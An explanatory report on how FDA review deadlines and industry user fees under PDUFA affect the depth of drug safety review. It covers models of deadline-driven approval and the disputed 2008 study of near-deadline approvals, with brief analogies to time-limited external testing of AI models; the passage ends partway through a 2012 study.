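# Review deadlines and user fees: how they affect the depth of safety review, and what follows for AI evaluation

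## How review clocks and user fees work

In the United States, a company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged it safe and effective. Since 1992, drug companies have paid for much of that review through user fees, which are payments by a regulated company to the body that reviews it. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of that year lets the FDA charge these fees, and in return the FDA promises to finish most reviews by a set date, called the goal date. The review clock is the count of days to that date. The FDA now has similar programmes for generic drugs and medical devices, and people who design safety testing for advanced AI models face the same questions of how long the examiner gets and who pays.

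User fees and review deadlines were a response to slow drug reviews. *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees as reauthorization process begins* (Eglovitch, 2025) reports that Andrew Kish, who directs an analysis office in the FDA's drug centre, recalled "backlogs of overdue applications" and too few staff. The *Primer* from the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute that thinks well of the programme, puts as much weight on unpredictability. By the late 1980s the FDA's workload had outgrown its funding from Congress, and waiting times varied so widely between FDA divisions that neither companies nor patients could plan. *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, by the political scientists Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), notes that critics objected to how long the FDA took over the drugs it approved, not to how many it rejected. Congress, the FDA, the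 industry and patient groups therefore agreed that fees would pay for more reviewers and that reviewers would work to deadlines.

### One application, from submission to decision

Every five years the FDA and the industry renegotiate the promises and write them into a commitment letter. The current letter, *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027*, sets a detailed calendar. Suppose a company submits a pill for ordinary ("standard") review on 1 January, and the pill is a novel drug, meaning the FDA has never approved its active ingredient.

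The two sides should have met at least two months before then to agree on what a complete application contains. Full reports of the main clinical trials must arrive on the first day, but lesser items, such as updated data on shelf life, may follow within 30 days.

The FDA then has 60 days, until 2 March, to decide whether the application is complete enough to review, and refuses to file it if it is not. Otherwise, the FDA sends the company a letter by day 74, in mid-March, with the problems noticed so far, the planned timetable and a first indication of whether it will call a public meeting of outside advisers.

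Physicians then judge the trial results, statisticians check the analysis, pharmacologists look at dosing, and chemists look at how the company makes the drug. These specialists write primary reviews, and more senior staff add secondary reviews. Inspectors visit trial sites, laboratories and factories. The FDA aims to finish these inspections by 1 November, which leaves two months to resolve any problems they find. Roughly halfway through the review, the team meets internally, then telephones the company to pass on significant issues, major safety concerns and requests for more information.

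For some drugs the FDA convenes an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts whose advice it doesn't have to follow. The committee should meet at least two months before the goal date, so by early November in this example. At least 12 days before that, the review team holds a "late-cycle meeting" with the company, and the FDA intends to have finished the primary and secondary reviews by then. So although the clock runs for ten months, most of the independent reading has to be finished by about 20 October, some seven and a half months after filing. If there is no committee, the late-cycle meeting generally falls at least three months before the goal date, which leaves seven months for reading. For an urgent drug on the shorter "priority" clock, it is nearer four months.

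The rest of the review is mostly negotiation. About eight weeks before the goal date, the FDA tells the company which studies it expects to require after approval. The two sides also settle the wording of the label, the official text doctors rely on for uses, doses and warnings. Then, by early January, the FDA either approves the drug or sends a "complete response", a letter that lists the deficiencies and ends the review cycle.

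Complete response letters are common. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025) gives preliminary first-cycle approval rates of 76 percent for priority applications and 68 percent for standard ones. The setback is often temporary, since a company can fix the problems and resubmit. Resubmitting starts a new review clock of two months for small matters or six months for larger ones.

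The time between review cycles, when the company has the file, does not count toward the FDA's goals, so the agency can meet every goal on a drug that takes years to approve. Ryoncil, a cell therapy from Mesoblast, went through three cycles, and the FDA met its goal in each. Reviewers had the file for a total of 19.4 months and Mesoblast had it for 39.2 months, so approval came almost five years after the first submission.

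### The clocks, and what happens when they run out

Carpenter and colleagues report that the FDA's goal for reviewing a standard drug was 12 months under the original Act of 1992 and 10 months after the 1997 renewal. The goal for priority drugs, which treat a condition with no satisfactory therapy or improve significantly on existing treatments, was six months throughout. In the letter that accompanied the 2012 renewal, the FDA moved the start of the clock for novel drugs from the day the application arrives to the end of the 60-day filing period. Citeline's *User Fee Goal Dates*, a trade tracker of pending decisions, gives the resulting times as 12 months from receipt for a standard novel drug and eight for a priority one. Measured from submission, the standard goal for novel drugs is therefore as long as it was in 1992.

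| Programme | Standard review | Priority review | Clock starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Act of 1992 | 12 months | 6 months | Receipt |
| After the 1997 renewal | 10 months | 6 months | Receipt |
| Since the 2012 renewal, novel drugs | 10 months (12 from receipt) | 6 months (8 from receipt) | End of 60-day filing period |
| Since the 2012 renewal, other new applications | 10 months | 6 months | Receipt |

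The FDA promises to "review and act on" 90 percent of each year's applications in time, so it can miss the date for one application in ten and still meet the goal. A complete response counts as acting, so the FDA can also meet a goal by turning a drug down. The FDA usually meets its goals. It met eight of its ten review goals for applications received in fiscal 2023 and all ten for those received in fiscal 2024. By the end of September 2025, it was on course to meet eight of the ten for applications received in fiscal 2025.

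Besides deadlines for deciding on applications, the commitment letter sets 32 procedural goals, on matters such as how fast the FDA schedules a meeting with a company or answers an appeal. In fiscal 2024 there were 12,770 actions under these goals, compared with 3,691 under the review goals, and the FDA met 25 of the 32. The people who review applications also handle many of these actions, so a fair amount of their daily work has deadlines that don't concern any drug's approval.

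These are all negotiated targets. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act sets an older deadline that looks stricter. The FDA has 180 days after filing to approve an application or offer the company a hearing, unless the two agree on more time. Before 1992 the agency routinely missed this deadline, with little consequence. Carpenter and colleagues write that the FDA then faced no time constraints on drug reviews, which overlooks the statutory deadline but is close to right in practice. The ten-month goal is longer than the statutory period but has had far more influence because money depends on it. According to Carpenter and colleagues, an FDA that kept missing its goals would risk embarrassment, pressure from Congress and the loss of tens of millions of dollars in fees that pay for staff.

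For a single late drug, though, the consequences are mild. The fee rules don't provide a refund for lateness, and a missed goal doesn't automatically approve the drug. The company waits while the FDA continues its review. In fiscal 2025, the FDA approved Ekterly, a novel drug on the standard clock, 12.5 months after receiving the application, half a month past its goal. Symvess, an engineered blood vessel on the priority clock, took 12.3 months against a goal of eight.

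If the FDA's review clock runs out without a decision today, the drug is neither approved nor refused. Under the drug law of 1938, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer who kept thalidomide off the American market in 1960 and 1961, had to keep finding the application incomplete so that the 60 days would start again. Congress abolished automatic approval in 1962. When approval is the default, the reviewer has to raise an objection in time, so a deadline of the same length affects the review differently.

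A stop-clock rule pauses the review clock while the applicant answers a question. The European Medicines Agency uses this rule, so its 210 days for a standard assessment exclude the days the company spends preparing answers. The FDA's clock keeps running while it waits for a reply, but the agency may extend the goal date by three months, once per cycle, if the company submits a major amendment, such as a new safety study. Except in rare circumstances, the FDA has agreed to grant this extension only when the new material could resolve the outstanding problems and lead to approval in that cycle. Reviewers can't extend the goal date just because they want more time. They can miss the goal, or they can send a complete response and take the matter up again when the company resubmits.

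### What companies pay, and what it buys

The FDA's page *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists the rates for fiscal 2027, which took effect on 1 October 2026. An application that needs clinical data now costs $4,600,753, and one without that requirement costs half as much. Companies also pay an annual programme fee of $416,857 for each prescription product on the market, up to five products per approved application. An application for a rare-disease drug is normally exempt from the application fee, and a small business can ask for a fee waiver for its first application.

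The application fee does not depend on approval. The company pays it on submission and gets 75 percent back if the FDA refuses to file the application. After a full review, the company gets nothing back, whatever the FDA decides, but it pays no second application fee if it resubmits after a rejection.

The FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan* describes user fees as pooled and "not a fee for service". The fees go into one fund, which the agency can spend on any activity the law allows, and a company has no say in who reads its application.

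The annual fee on marketed products gives the FDA less reason to approve more of them than it might seem, because the statute prescribes how to calculate a revenue target for each year and the FDA then sets the fees to reach it. One more product on the market mostly means that companies divide the same total among more products. For fiscal 2027, the base revenue rose by almost 6 percent, to $1.52 billion, while the application fee fell by 1.7 percent and the programme fee by 5.7 percent, according to *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs. A year earlier, all the rates had risen by 9 percent, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2026 user fee rates*. Any influence the industry has through the fees is more likely to come from negotiating the whole programme than from any single approval.

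About half of the FDA's entire budget comes from user fees paid by industry, Eglovitch reports. The share is much higher for drug review. Fees covered 78 percent of that programme in 2024, up from 7 percent in 1993, while the programme grew from $135 million in 1992 to $1.7 billion. In fiscal 2025, fees paid $1.36 billion of the programme's $1.76 billion cost. In the Office of New Drugs, the largest group of staff in the programme, fees paid for the equivalent of 1,224 full-time employees and taxpayers paid for 88.

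To keep the FDA from being funded entirely by user fees, Congress lets the agency collect them only if congressional funding stays above a set baseline. People in the field call this condition the trigger. The FDA must also document each year that it has met the legal conditions for collecting and spending the fees.

The arrangement also expires every five years. Congress has renewed it six times, most recently in 2022, and the present authority, PDUFA VII, ends in September 2027. The FDA must send Congress its final proposals for a successor by 15 January 2027. The law requires the agency to consult patient and consumer groups at least monthly while it negotiates with the industry. The FDA's *PDUFA VIII* page lists more than fifty sessions with industry between early November 2025 and early January 2026, and three with other stakeholders. Many of the industry sessions dealt with narrow technical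 matters, so the count exaggerates the imbalance somewhat. Still, the FDA negotiates its review deadlines with the industry whose products it reviews, and the industry's negotiators know that most of the reviewers' pay would stop without a renewal.

User fees let the FDA employ more reviewers, but only if it can hire and keep them. Employment in its drug centre rose from 1,041 in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, according to figures from Carpenter and colleagues, though the starting year is well before the fees and some of the growth must have other causes. By September 2025 the centre had the equivalent of 4,951 full-time staff, not all of them on drug review. The FDA promised to add 352 posts under the current programme and had filled 275 by then, but only 24 of those hires came in fiscal 2025, down from 100 the year before. *US FDA Layoffs Did Not Curtail Some PDUFA Spending* (Gingery, 2026) reports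 that payroll costs still rose that year, despite layoffs and voluntary departures.

### Review depth, and four rules that people confuse

Review depth is how much a reviewer examines, tests independently and follows up before deciding. For example, a statistician who reruns the company's analysis from the raw patient data reviews it more deeply than one who only reads the summary. A physician who notices an unusual cluster of liver results adds depth by asking about it and pressing further after the first answer.

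Nobody measures the depth of a safety review directly. The usual proxies are hours spent, expertise, the number of questions asked and the number of faults found. The FDA reports that an application for a novel drug or a biological product takes 7,849 staff hours on average, nearly four working years for one person, and that other new drug applications take 2,922. These are three-year averages of effort, and they would be the same if half the hours went into formatting and meetings.

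Carpenter and colleagues draw a related distinction between procedural quality, which is how diligently the agency reviewed a drug, and outcome quality, which is whether errors and harms resulted. Clinical trials with a few thousand patients will miss a side effect that strikes one person in fifty thousand, however carefully the FDA reads them, and a careless review does no harm if the drug happens to be safe. A drug's safety record after approval is therefore indirect evidence of how thorough its review was. It is also the evidence researchers can count most easily, and much of the dispute over PDUFA is about how far it can substitute for other evidence.

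Arguments about deadlines often go wrong because "deadline" covers several different rules. PDUFA sets a maximum time for the reviewer. Carpenter and colleagues compare it to a university dean who forbids professors to spend more than 30 minutes on a term paper. The rule changes nothing if the professors were already spending only 15 minutes. If they were spending an hour, we would want to know whether they actually finish sooner and whether the students get worse comments. Whether a maximum makes review less thorough therefore depends on how long the work would otherwise have taken, and a maximum that comes with extra staff may not make it less thorough at all.

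A rule can also guarantee the reviewer a minimum amount of time, as if the dean forbade students to take their papers back until the professor had had them for 30 minutes. The FDA's drug programme has few such guarantees. One is that the advisory committee should get its final questions at least two days before it meets. The main review has no minimum, so the FDA may decide early, and it tries to for important drugs. For example, it approved the cancer treatment Avmapki Fakzynja after 6.2 months, when the goal allowed eight. The reviewers hardly need a minimum, since no company can sell the drug until they finish.

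Outside testers of AI models often have to fit their work into whatever time is left before a release date the developer has chosen. People call this a deadline too, but it is very different from a goal date at the FDA, because a late drug review delays the product, while late AI testing delays only the report if the testers have no power to hold up the release.

Who pays the reviewer is a separate matter, since either taxpayers or companies can fund a review, with or without a strict deadline. A company might hire its own examiner or pay into a common fund, as drug makers do, and the two arrangements give the examiner quite different reasons to please it.

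Congress introduced review deadlines and user fees in the same Act in 1992, which makes their effects hard to separate. Fees pay for more reviewers, which should allow a deeper review of each application, while a deadline can only reduce depth or leave it unchanged. A simple comparison of drug reviews before and after 1992 measures the combined effect, so a finding of no change could mean that neither mattered or that they cancelled out.

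## What theory predicts when a reviewer faces a deadline

A reviewer gathers evidence over time and has to decide when there is enough to stop, which mathematicians call a stopping problem. Another week of study may turn up a fault, but it also keeps a possibly useful product from the people waiting for it.

Most of the harm from delay falls on people outside the agency. Wu (2025), in a law review article on statutory deadlines, cites a federal appeals court's 1980 warning that delay can deprive companies, their competitors and the public of rights and economic opportunities. The basic case for a deadline is that reviewers who don't feel those losses may study for too long. Most of the theoretical work is about a deadline's other effects.

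### What another week of testing is worth

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that one product in ten has a serious flaw, and that each week of testing has a 20 percent chance of finding the flaw if there is one. If a tester has found nothing after n weeks, the chance that the product has the flaw anyway is

0.1 × 0.8ⁿ / (0.1 × 0.8ⁿ + 0.9)

Here 0.1 × 0.8ⁿ is the chance that the flaw exists and n weeks of testing all missed it, and 0.9 is the chance that there is no flaw. The first clean week lowers the risk from 10 percent to 8.2 percent, while the eighth lowers it only from 2.3 percent to 1.8 percent. If every week of delay does the same amount of harm, eventually another week of testing reduces the risk too little to justify the delay.

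| Testing so far, with nothing found | Remaining risk, if each week has a 20% chance of finding the flaw | Remaining risk, if each week has a 2% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 3 weeks | 5.4% | 9.5% |
| 3 weeks with doubled effort | 2.8% | 9.0% |
| 8 weeks | 1.8% | 8.6% |

A tester who has to stop after three weeks leaves almost three times as much risk as one who has eight. Doubling the effort fits six weeks of work into three and removes most of the difference, but only if the work can be done in parallel. Two testers can try different things at once, but they can't make a month-long experiment finish in two weeks or ask a follow-up question before the first answer comes back.

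The last column is for a flaw that testing rarely reveals. Eight weeks of testing that find nothing barely lower the risk that the flaw is present, and it would take about 37 such weeks to bring that risk down to 5 percent. A tester will probably miss a flaw like this under either deadline. The choice between three weeks and eight matters most for flaws that are moderately hard to find, which a tester would probably catch in eight weeks but could easily miss in three.

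### A bonus for approving on time

In the illustration the deadline simply cuts the testing short. A deadline can also change what the reviewer is willing to accept, and two political scientists at Harvard built a model of that effect. Carpenter and Grimmer (2009), in *The Downside of Deadlines*, imagine a regulator who watches evidence about a drug accumulate and chooses when to approve it. She starts with a rough guess about the drug's quality, and each period brings noisy information about it. Her uncertainty after t periods is

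V(t) = 1 / (1/s + t/σ²)

where s is her uncertainty at the start and σ² is the amount of noise in the evidence. If both equal 1, the first period halves her uncertainty, while the tenth takes it only from 1/10 to 1/11. Adverse events, such as a case of severe liver damage, arrive at random moments and knock her assessment down.

The regulator approves the drug as soon as her assessment reaches a certain standard. This standard falls over time, because there is less and less to learn by waiting. She also treats approval as practically irreversible, since withdrawing a drug would make her mistake public.

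Carpenter and Grimmer then add a deadline, modelled as a bonus for approving the drug by a set date or, equivalently, a penalty for missing it. Because the bonus is finite, the regulator will still miss the deadline for some drugs. Until that date, she gains more from approving, so she accepts weaker evidence. Afterwards the bonus disappears and her standard jumps back up. A drug that was almost good enough the day before must now wait for more favourable evidence to build up. Approvals therefore stop for a while after the deadline, and approval times form two clusters, one on either side of the gap.

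A deadline speeds up approval in this model. In simulations with a deadline at 26 periods, the average time to approval was 75.8 periods when the bonus was 0.5 and 11.4 when it was 10. Approval times can also become less predictable, because some drugs are approved early and the rest wait longer. Carpenter and Grimmer emphasize this effect, but in the example they plot, the standard deviation rises only from 1,117 to 1,122.

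The downside is more wrongful approvals, meaning approvals that the regulator would regret by her own standards if she knew the drug's true quality. Carpenter and Grimmer prove that a larger bonus never makes these less likely. In their simulations, a small increase does almost nothing when the bonus is low. The error rate climbs steeply between bonuses of about 11 and 13, then levels off at higher values.

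For example, suppose a hundred drugs under review ought to fail. By luck, the evidence for each drug peaks at some point during the review. Lowering the standard lets through the drugs whose peaks fall between the old standard and the new one. If most of the peaks are at similar levels, the first reductions let through very few bad drugs, the next let through many, and later ones let through few because hardly any are left.

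Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* quotes Carpenter as saying that doubling the penalty "could quadruple, or more, the size of the error." That is possible on the steep part of the curve, but on the flat parts doubling it might change nothing. Because the units of the bonus are arbitrary, we can't use the model to determine which part of the curve the FDA is on. Legislators might therefore raise the pressure several times without visible harm, conclude that doing so is safe, and then raise it again to a level where the error grows sharply.

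Carpenter and Grimmer also prove that, if the bonus stays the same, moving the deadline *later* can only increase wrongful approvals or leave them unchanged. This is because the regulator in their model can study a drug for as long as she likes, and the deadline only determines how long the bonus for approving it is available. The model therefore describes a reviewer who lowers her standards, but not one who has to stop testing, like the reviewer in the earlier illustration. Real deadlines can have both effects. More time helps a reviewer who can't finish the tests, but does little for one with too strong a reason to approve.

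A bigger gap between the model and the FDA is that the model's regulator can only approve or keep waiting, and only approval earns the bonus. At the FDA, a refusal also meets the goal. If any decision earns the reward, a deadline might produce hasty refusals as easily as hasty approvals.

Carpenter has described pressures that would reward approval more than refusal. He told Harvard Magazine that the main penalty for missing the date on any one drug is criticism, and that investors, financial analysts and patient groups all weigh in as the date approaches. Most of them presumably want the drug on the market, so a refusal won't satisfy them. This makes the one-sided bonus more believable, but it is a claim about the politics around the FDA and needs its own evidence.

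Even if the model is right, deadlines may be worth having. Carpenter and Grimmer say they haven't shown that deadlines are harmful on balance. The benefit of getting good drugs to patients sooner may outweigh the harm from extra mistakes, especially if the regulator would otherwise care less about delay than the public does.

### Why rare harms slip through

Reviewers get blood pressure readings and pain scores for every patient, and each adds a little to what they know. Heart attacks and liver failures are rare, but each one matters a great deal. An earlier companion paper, *Dynamic Stochastic Learning in Regulatory Optimization* (Carpenter and Grimmer 2007), focuses on this difference. A regulator learns quickly about outcomes measured in every patient and slowly about rare events. Favorable evidence accumulates only gradually, while unfavorable evidence can arrive all at once or not at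 all.

In their model, rare events occur at random at an average rate of λ per month, so the chance of seeing none in t months is e^(−λt). If a warning sign appears once every 20 months on average, a reviewer has a 61 percent chance of seeing none in ten months and a 30 percent chance of seeing none in 24. The drug looks safer with each month that passes without one.

This makes the regulator's first guess important. If she starts out too optimistic about a drug's effect on blood pressure, she can soon correct the error from the data, but if she underestimates a rare danger, she may have to decide before any evidence reveals the mistake. Underestimating the danger also starts her closer to the standard for approval, so a run of lucky results is more likely to lead her to approve a bad drug. Carpenter and Grimmer show that, for any given deadline bonus, errors become more likely as the rare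 events become more serious.

The manuscript also argues that people's first guesses about rare events are worse than their guesses about common ones. The support for this is thin. Part of it depends on which parameter of the danger distribution the regulator gets wrong. The rest is an example about a family that drives 400 miles because it overestimates the risk of a plane crash, with the word "citation" in place of a reference. Learning about rare events is slow regardless of whether first guesses are worse, and this is a sounder reason to expect deadlines to work badly when harms are rare.

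It applies less neatly to drugs than the running example suggests, because companies have usually finished their main trials before they apply. An extra month of review gives the FDA more time to find and interpret the liver cases already in the file, but it doesn't add patients to the trial. A longer review therefore helps with rare harms only if the file contains evidence of them that a shorter review would miss.

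### The same hours in fewer months

Carpenter and Grimmer treat a month of review as a month of learning. This can be badly wrong in an office with a backlog, where a file may sit untouched for much of the time. They acknowledge that they left out queues, and a second illustration shows how much this matters.

Suppose an agency receives 60 files a year and has 120 reviewers who each work 1,500 hours a year. That is 180,000 hours a year, or 3,000 hours a file. As long as the agency finishes as many files as it receives, each file gets 3,000 hours whether its review takes ten months or 24. Shorter reviews reduce the number of files open at once, which equals the number arriving each year multiplied by the years each one stays (Little's law). At 24 months there are 120 open files, each with the equivalent of one reviewer, while at ten months there are 50, each with the equivalent of 2.4.

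Reducing the number of open files from 120 to 50 takes extra work. If the files are half finished on average, clearing the surplus 70 takes 105,000 hours, or seven months' work for the entire staff. An agency that has to do this without more people will be tempted to spend less time on each file, so a new deadline could make reviews shallower for a few years and then have no further effect on the average file.

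Some files need more work than average. One that needs 6,000 hours would occupy 4.8 reviewers for ten months, and the extra reviewers would have to come from other files with their own deadlines. Without a deadline, 2.4 reviewers could take 20 months. Problems found late are even harder to handle. If a possible liver problem emerges one month before the goal date, the usual 2.4 reviewers have 300 hours left between them. If investigating it takes 1,000 hours, the agency has to borrow staff, miss the date, refuse the drug or accept the uncertainty.

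A deadline can therefore do most of its harm in a few difficult reviews, even when the average number of hours per file looks adequate. Carpenter and Grimmer suggest that a product's eventual safety may also depend on how long the reviewer has spent learning about it, though their model leaves this out too. If longer study leads to better warnings for doctors, for instance, a hurried review results in worse warnings even when approval was the right decision.

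### Lateness is easier to see than error

*Deadlines in Administrative Law* (Gersen and O'Connell, 2008) explains why legislatures use deadlines in many fields besides medicine. Congress hands decisions to agencies because the agencies know more, which makes it difficult for Congress to dictate what the decisions should be, but it can still dictate when they are due. Courts are in a similar position, because when an agency does nothing, about all a judge can do is order it to act by a certain date.

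Deadlines can force a reluctant agency to act and make it answerable for delay. Gersen and O'Connell also list drawbacks, including worse decisions and a shift of staff from work without deadlines to work with them. At a drug regulator, the neglected work might be monitoring drugs already on sale. Deadlines can also encourage procedural shortcuts. Gersen and O'Connell found that US agencies with deadlines made more use of interim final rules, which depart from the usual public notice-and-comment procedure. They also found that many courts excuse an agency for skipping required steps when it has a statutory deadline to meet.

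Their data cover the writing of general regulations, so they are only a loose guide to product reviews. Deadlines sped agencies up only modestly in those data, which fits with how often agencies ignore them. Mastrodimos (2023), a law review note, reports that federal agencies have missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines. Deadlines have little effect when missing them has no consequences, as with the FDA's old 180-day limit.

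An agency is much more likely to face consequences for a late review than for a poor one. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) describes how members of Congress can write letters to a slow agency, call its director to a committee hearing, or threaten its funding. Nothing comparable happens when a reviewer reads a file too quickly, because nobody outside the agency knows. Carpenter and colleagues point out that punishment for a missed deadline is certain, measurable and quick, whereas the damage from a bad decision is uncertain and may take years to appear, if it appears at all. They also note that cutting a slow agency's budget can make it slower.

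A reviewer may well give more weight to criticism next month than to a small chance of scandal in five years. But a drug regulator can lose its reputation if its approvals injure people, and the regulator in Carpenter and Grimmer's model is careful because it fears this. Whether that fear offsets the pressure to be on time probably varies by agency. The fear should be weakest where errors are hard to trace back to the review.

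Economists have a more favourable argument, that deadlines make people work harder. *Deadlines in Product Development* analyses a firm that pays someone to lead a project that may or may not succeed. It starts from the observation that many projects are still worth continuing when the deadline ends them. But if they were allowed to continue, generous rewards for late success would weaken the incentive to make an effort. Similarly, reviewers may have less reason to open a difficult file today if they can open it next month. Carpenter and Grimmer rule this out by assuming that evidence arrives at the same rate whatever the deadline. A fixed date isn't the only way to get the effort, however. Frakes and Wasserman (2024), in *Deadlines Versus Continuous Incentives*, found that bonuses tied to daily measures of delay cut waiting times at the US patent office without making examinations less accurate.

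### What fees add

User fees pay for extra reviewers, who can gather more information per week. In the testing illustration, doubling the effort over the same three weeks cuts the remaining risk from 5.4 percent to 2.8 percent. In Carpenter and Grimmer's model, extra reviewers would reduce the noise, σ², so the regulator would reach the same certainty sooner. With enough extra staff, a review could become both faster and deeper.

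This argument supports more funding from any source. Harvard Magazine reports that Carpenter's own remedy is more funding for FDA staff, which either taxpayers or companies could provide. The case for fees in particular depends on expecting that Congress won't pay enough, as it didn't before 1992.

When Congress passed PDUFA, critics charged that user fees created a conflict of interest by making the FDA rely on drug companies for funds. In the stopping model, a reviewer who gains from pleasing the applicant has a larger payoff from approval. This lowers her standard for approval in the same way as a deadline bonus, but throughout the review.

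The strength of this effect depends on what the reviewer has to do to get paid. An examiner chosen by the company can lose the next contract by reporting something unwelcome. Pooled fees protect an FDA reviewer from that. But the agency still depends on the industry as a whole, and its promises in return for the fees are largely about timing. So at the FDA, the fees may matter less as a reward for approving drugs than as pressure to meet deadlines. In the model, that means a bigger bonus for approving on time.

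We can't tell from theory whether the extra capacity outweighs the extra pressure. A reviewer with twice the help will face fewer doubtful files on the last day, but may treat each one less strictly.

### Which predictions data can test

The clearest prediction is that approvals should bunch just before the deadline and become scarce just after it. Carpenter and colleagues also compare approvals with those at the same point in the review before deadlines existed, since approvals might cluster at ten months for some unrelated reason. The predicted scarcity is firmer than the predicted peak because it follows directly from the jump in the regulator's standard. The 2007 paper by Carpenter and Grimmer proves the peak only for some period before the deadline, which might be short. FDA approvals do pile up before the goal date, but this shows only that the deadline affects when reviewers decide.

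Theory predicts that drugs approved just before a deadline will turn out to have more safety problems. Finding this pattern wouldn't prove that haste caused the problems, because difficult applications may run late anyway. For example, *Deadlines, Workflows, Task Sorting, and Work Quality* found that patent filings cluster at the end of the month, and that the filings made then are both lower in quality and more complex. A researcher who looked only at quality would blame haste for problems that are partly due to harder cases.

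Carpenter and Grimmer suggest comparing approvals immediately before the deadline with approvals immediately after it, assuming that chance decides which side a drug falls on. Their own model casts doubt on that assumption, because it predicts that very few approvals will come immediately after the deadline and that later ones will have met a higher standard. Reviewers who know the date also choose which drugs to finish in time. The comparison is still informative if the drugs on either side look alike in other respects, but it is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment would provide.

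Comparing the years before and after 1992 has a different weakness, because the deadlines came with many new staff. Carpenter and Grimmer say that FDA staff almost doubled between 1988 and 2002, and they call a direct test of the deadlines "nearly impossible". Instead, they look at how widely approval times for priority drugs varied. More staff should have reduced this variation. The average time fell by over five months, but the variation didn't shrink, and they suggest that deadlines are the most likely reason. This is weak evidence, because many other things changed at the FDA in those years.

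To separate the effect of deadlines from the effect of dependence on fees, a researcher could look at drugs approved well before their goal dates. If deadlines are the problem, safety problems should concentrate near the goal date. If reviewers have become more lenient because companies fund them, drugs approved early should have more safety problems too. The steep part of the error curve is the hardest to check, because a researcher would have to measure how much an agency gains by being on time. The FDA studies that Carpenter and Grimmer draw on didn't measure that gain.

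## Drugs approved just before a deadline

In March 2008, Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that FDA approvals did cluster just before the goal date, and that these drugs had more problems after going on sale. The FDA disputed their data within a day.

### The 2008 study and the FDA's list

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* compares novel drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before the goal date with those it approved at other times. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn looked for three later signs of trouble: the company withdrew the drug for safety reasons, the FDA added a boxed warning (the most serious safety warning on a drug label), or the company stopped selling one of the drug's dosage forms, such as a particular strength of tablet. The last sign is the weakest, because a company can drop a dosage form simply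 for selling badly.

The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 20 percent chance is odds of 0.25. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. The odds of withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for drugs approved near the deadline as for other drugs. The odds ratio was 4.4 for a new boxed warning and 3.3 for a discontinued dosage form. These estimates were very imprecise. For withdrawals, the 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, ran from 1.3 to 27.8.

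Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reported that the FDA could not reproduce the numbers. Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple of the FDA wrote to the journal, and the agency put its own data online. The data cover 314 novel drugs that the FDA received from 1993 to 2004 and approved by the end of 2005, and include withdrawals and new boxed warnings up to December 2007.

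| Outcome on the FDA's list | Near-deadline approvals (88 drugs) | All other approvals (226 drugs) | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety | 5 (5.7%) | 6 (2.7%) | 0.19 |
| New boxed warning | 10 (11.4%) | 19 (8.4%) | 0.395 |

A p-value of 0.19 means that a gap at least this large would occur about one time in five if the deadline made no difference. Neither gap is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, though both are in the direction that Carpenter and his colleagues reported. For withdrawals, the FDA's counts give an odds ratio of 2.2, with an interval from about 0.7 to 7.4, so they are compatible with both no effect and the original 5.5. For boxed warnings, the odds ratio is 1.4 and the interval ends at about 3.1, so the counts are not compatible with the original 4.4.

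Carpenter replied in July with corrected data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that he admitted leaving out "four or five" boxed warnings, but said the FDA had "missed a whole bunch" too. He also released his raw data and a 151-page memo. In the corrected data, 15 percent of the 88 near-deadline drugs later received a boxed warning or left the market for safety reasons, compared with 5 percent of the 226 others. The original figures were 14 percent and 3 percent.

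The FDA and Carpenter agreed on how often near-deadline drugs had serious problems, but their counts for the comparison group differed by about a dozen drugs. Merging the FDA's two lists and counting each drug once gives 13 of the 88 near-deadline drugs, or 15 percent, the same as Carpenter's figure. Among the other 226 drugs, the FDA lists 23 with a serious problem, while Carpenter's 5 percent works out to about 11. That difference lowers the odds ratio from about 3.4 on Carpenter's count to 1.5 on the FDA's.

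A boxed warning can have little to do with the original review. Seven of the 19 warnings in the FDA's comparison group were for antidepressants and antipsychotics, and the FDA required similar warnings on other drugs of the same kind. Excluding only those seven would be unfair, because the near-deadline group also has clusters of related warnings. Avandia and Actos, two closely related diabetes drugs, received boxed warnings on the same day in August 2007. The antibiotic Trovan counts twice because its tablet and its injection have different active ingredients.

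With only 11 withdrawals, reclassifying a single drug can also change the odds ratio considerably. Moving one withdrawn drug from the comparison group to the near-deadline group would raise it from 2.2 to 3.2, and moving one the other way would lower it to 1.5. It isn't always clear which group a drug belongs in. The FDA counted approvals as near-deadline only if they came in the first cycle and in the last two months of the ordinary clock, and it noted that an application's real goal date might differ. A drug approved on its last permitted day would still count among the "other" approvals if the FDA had extended its goal date by three months, or if it had come back for a second cycle with a new clock.

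This may have happened often. Fierce Pharma reported that Douglas Throckmorton, then deputy director of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. But only 28 percent of the drugs on the FDA's list count as near-deadline approvals. If Throckmorton was right, many of the other 226 were also approved close to a deadline. Including them in the comparison group would tend to hide a real effect.

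### A larger study in 2012

Carpenter and colleagues studied timing and safety separately. For timing, they used 1,034 novel drugs that the FDA approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the approval hazard, which is the chance that the FDA approves a drug in that month if it hasn't already done so. They adjusted for the number of staff in the drug centre because user fees and deadlines were introduced together.

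For priority drugs, which have a six-month goal, the hazard of approval in month six was about 17 times as high under the deadline as before deadlines were introduced. The ratio was about 2 in month four and 1.5 in month eight. These ratios must compare the same month in the two eras, because the figures for the two eras are inverses of each other (0.057 and 17.5 for month six), although Carpenter and colleagues describe them as relative to a common baseline.

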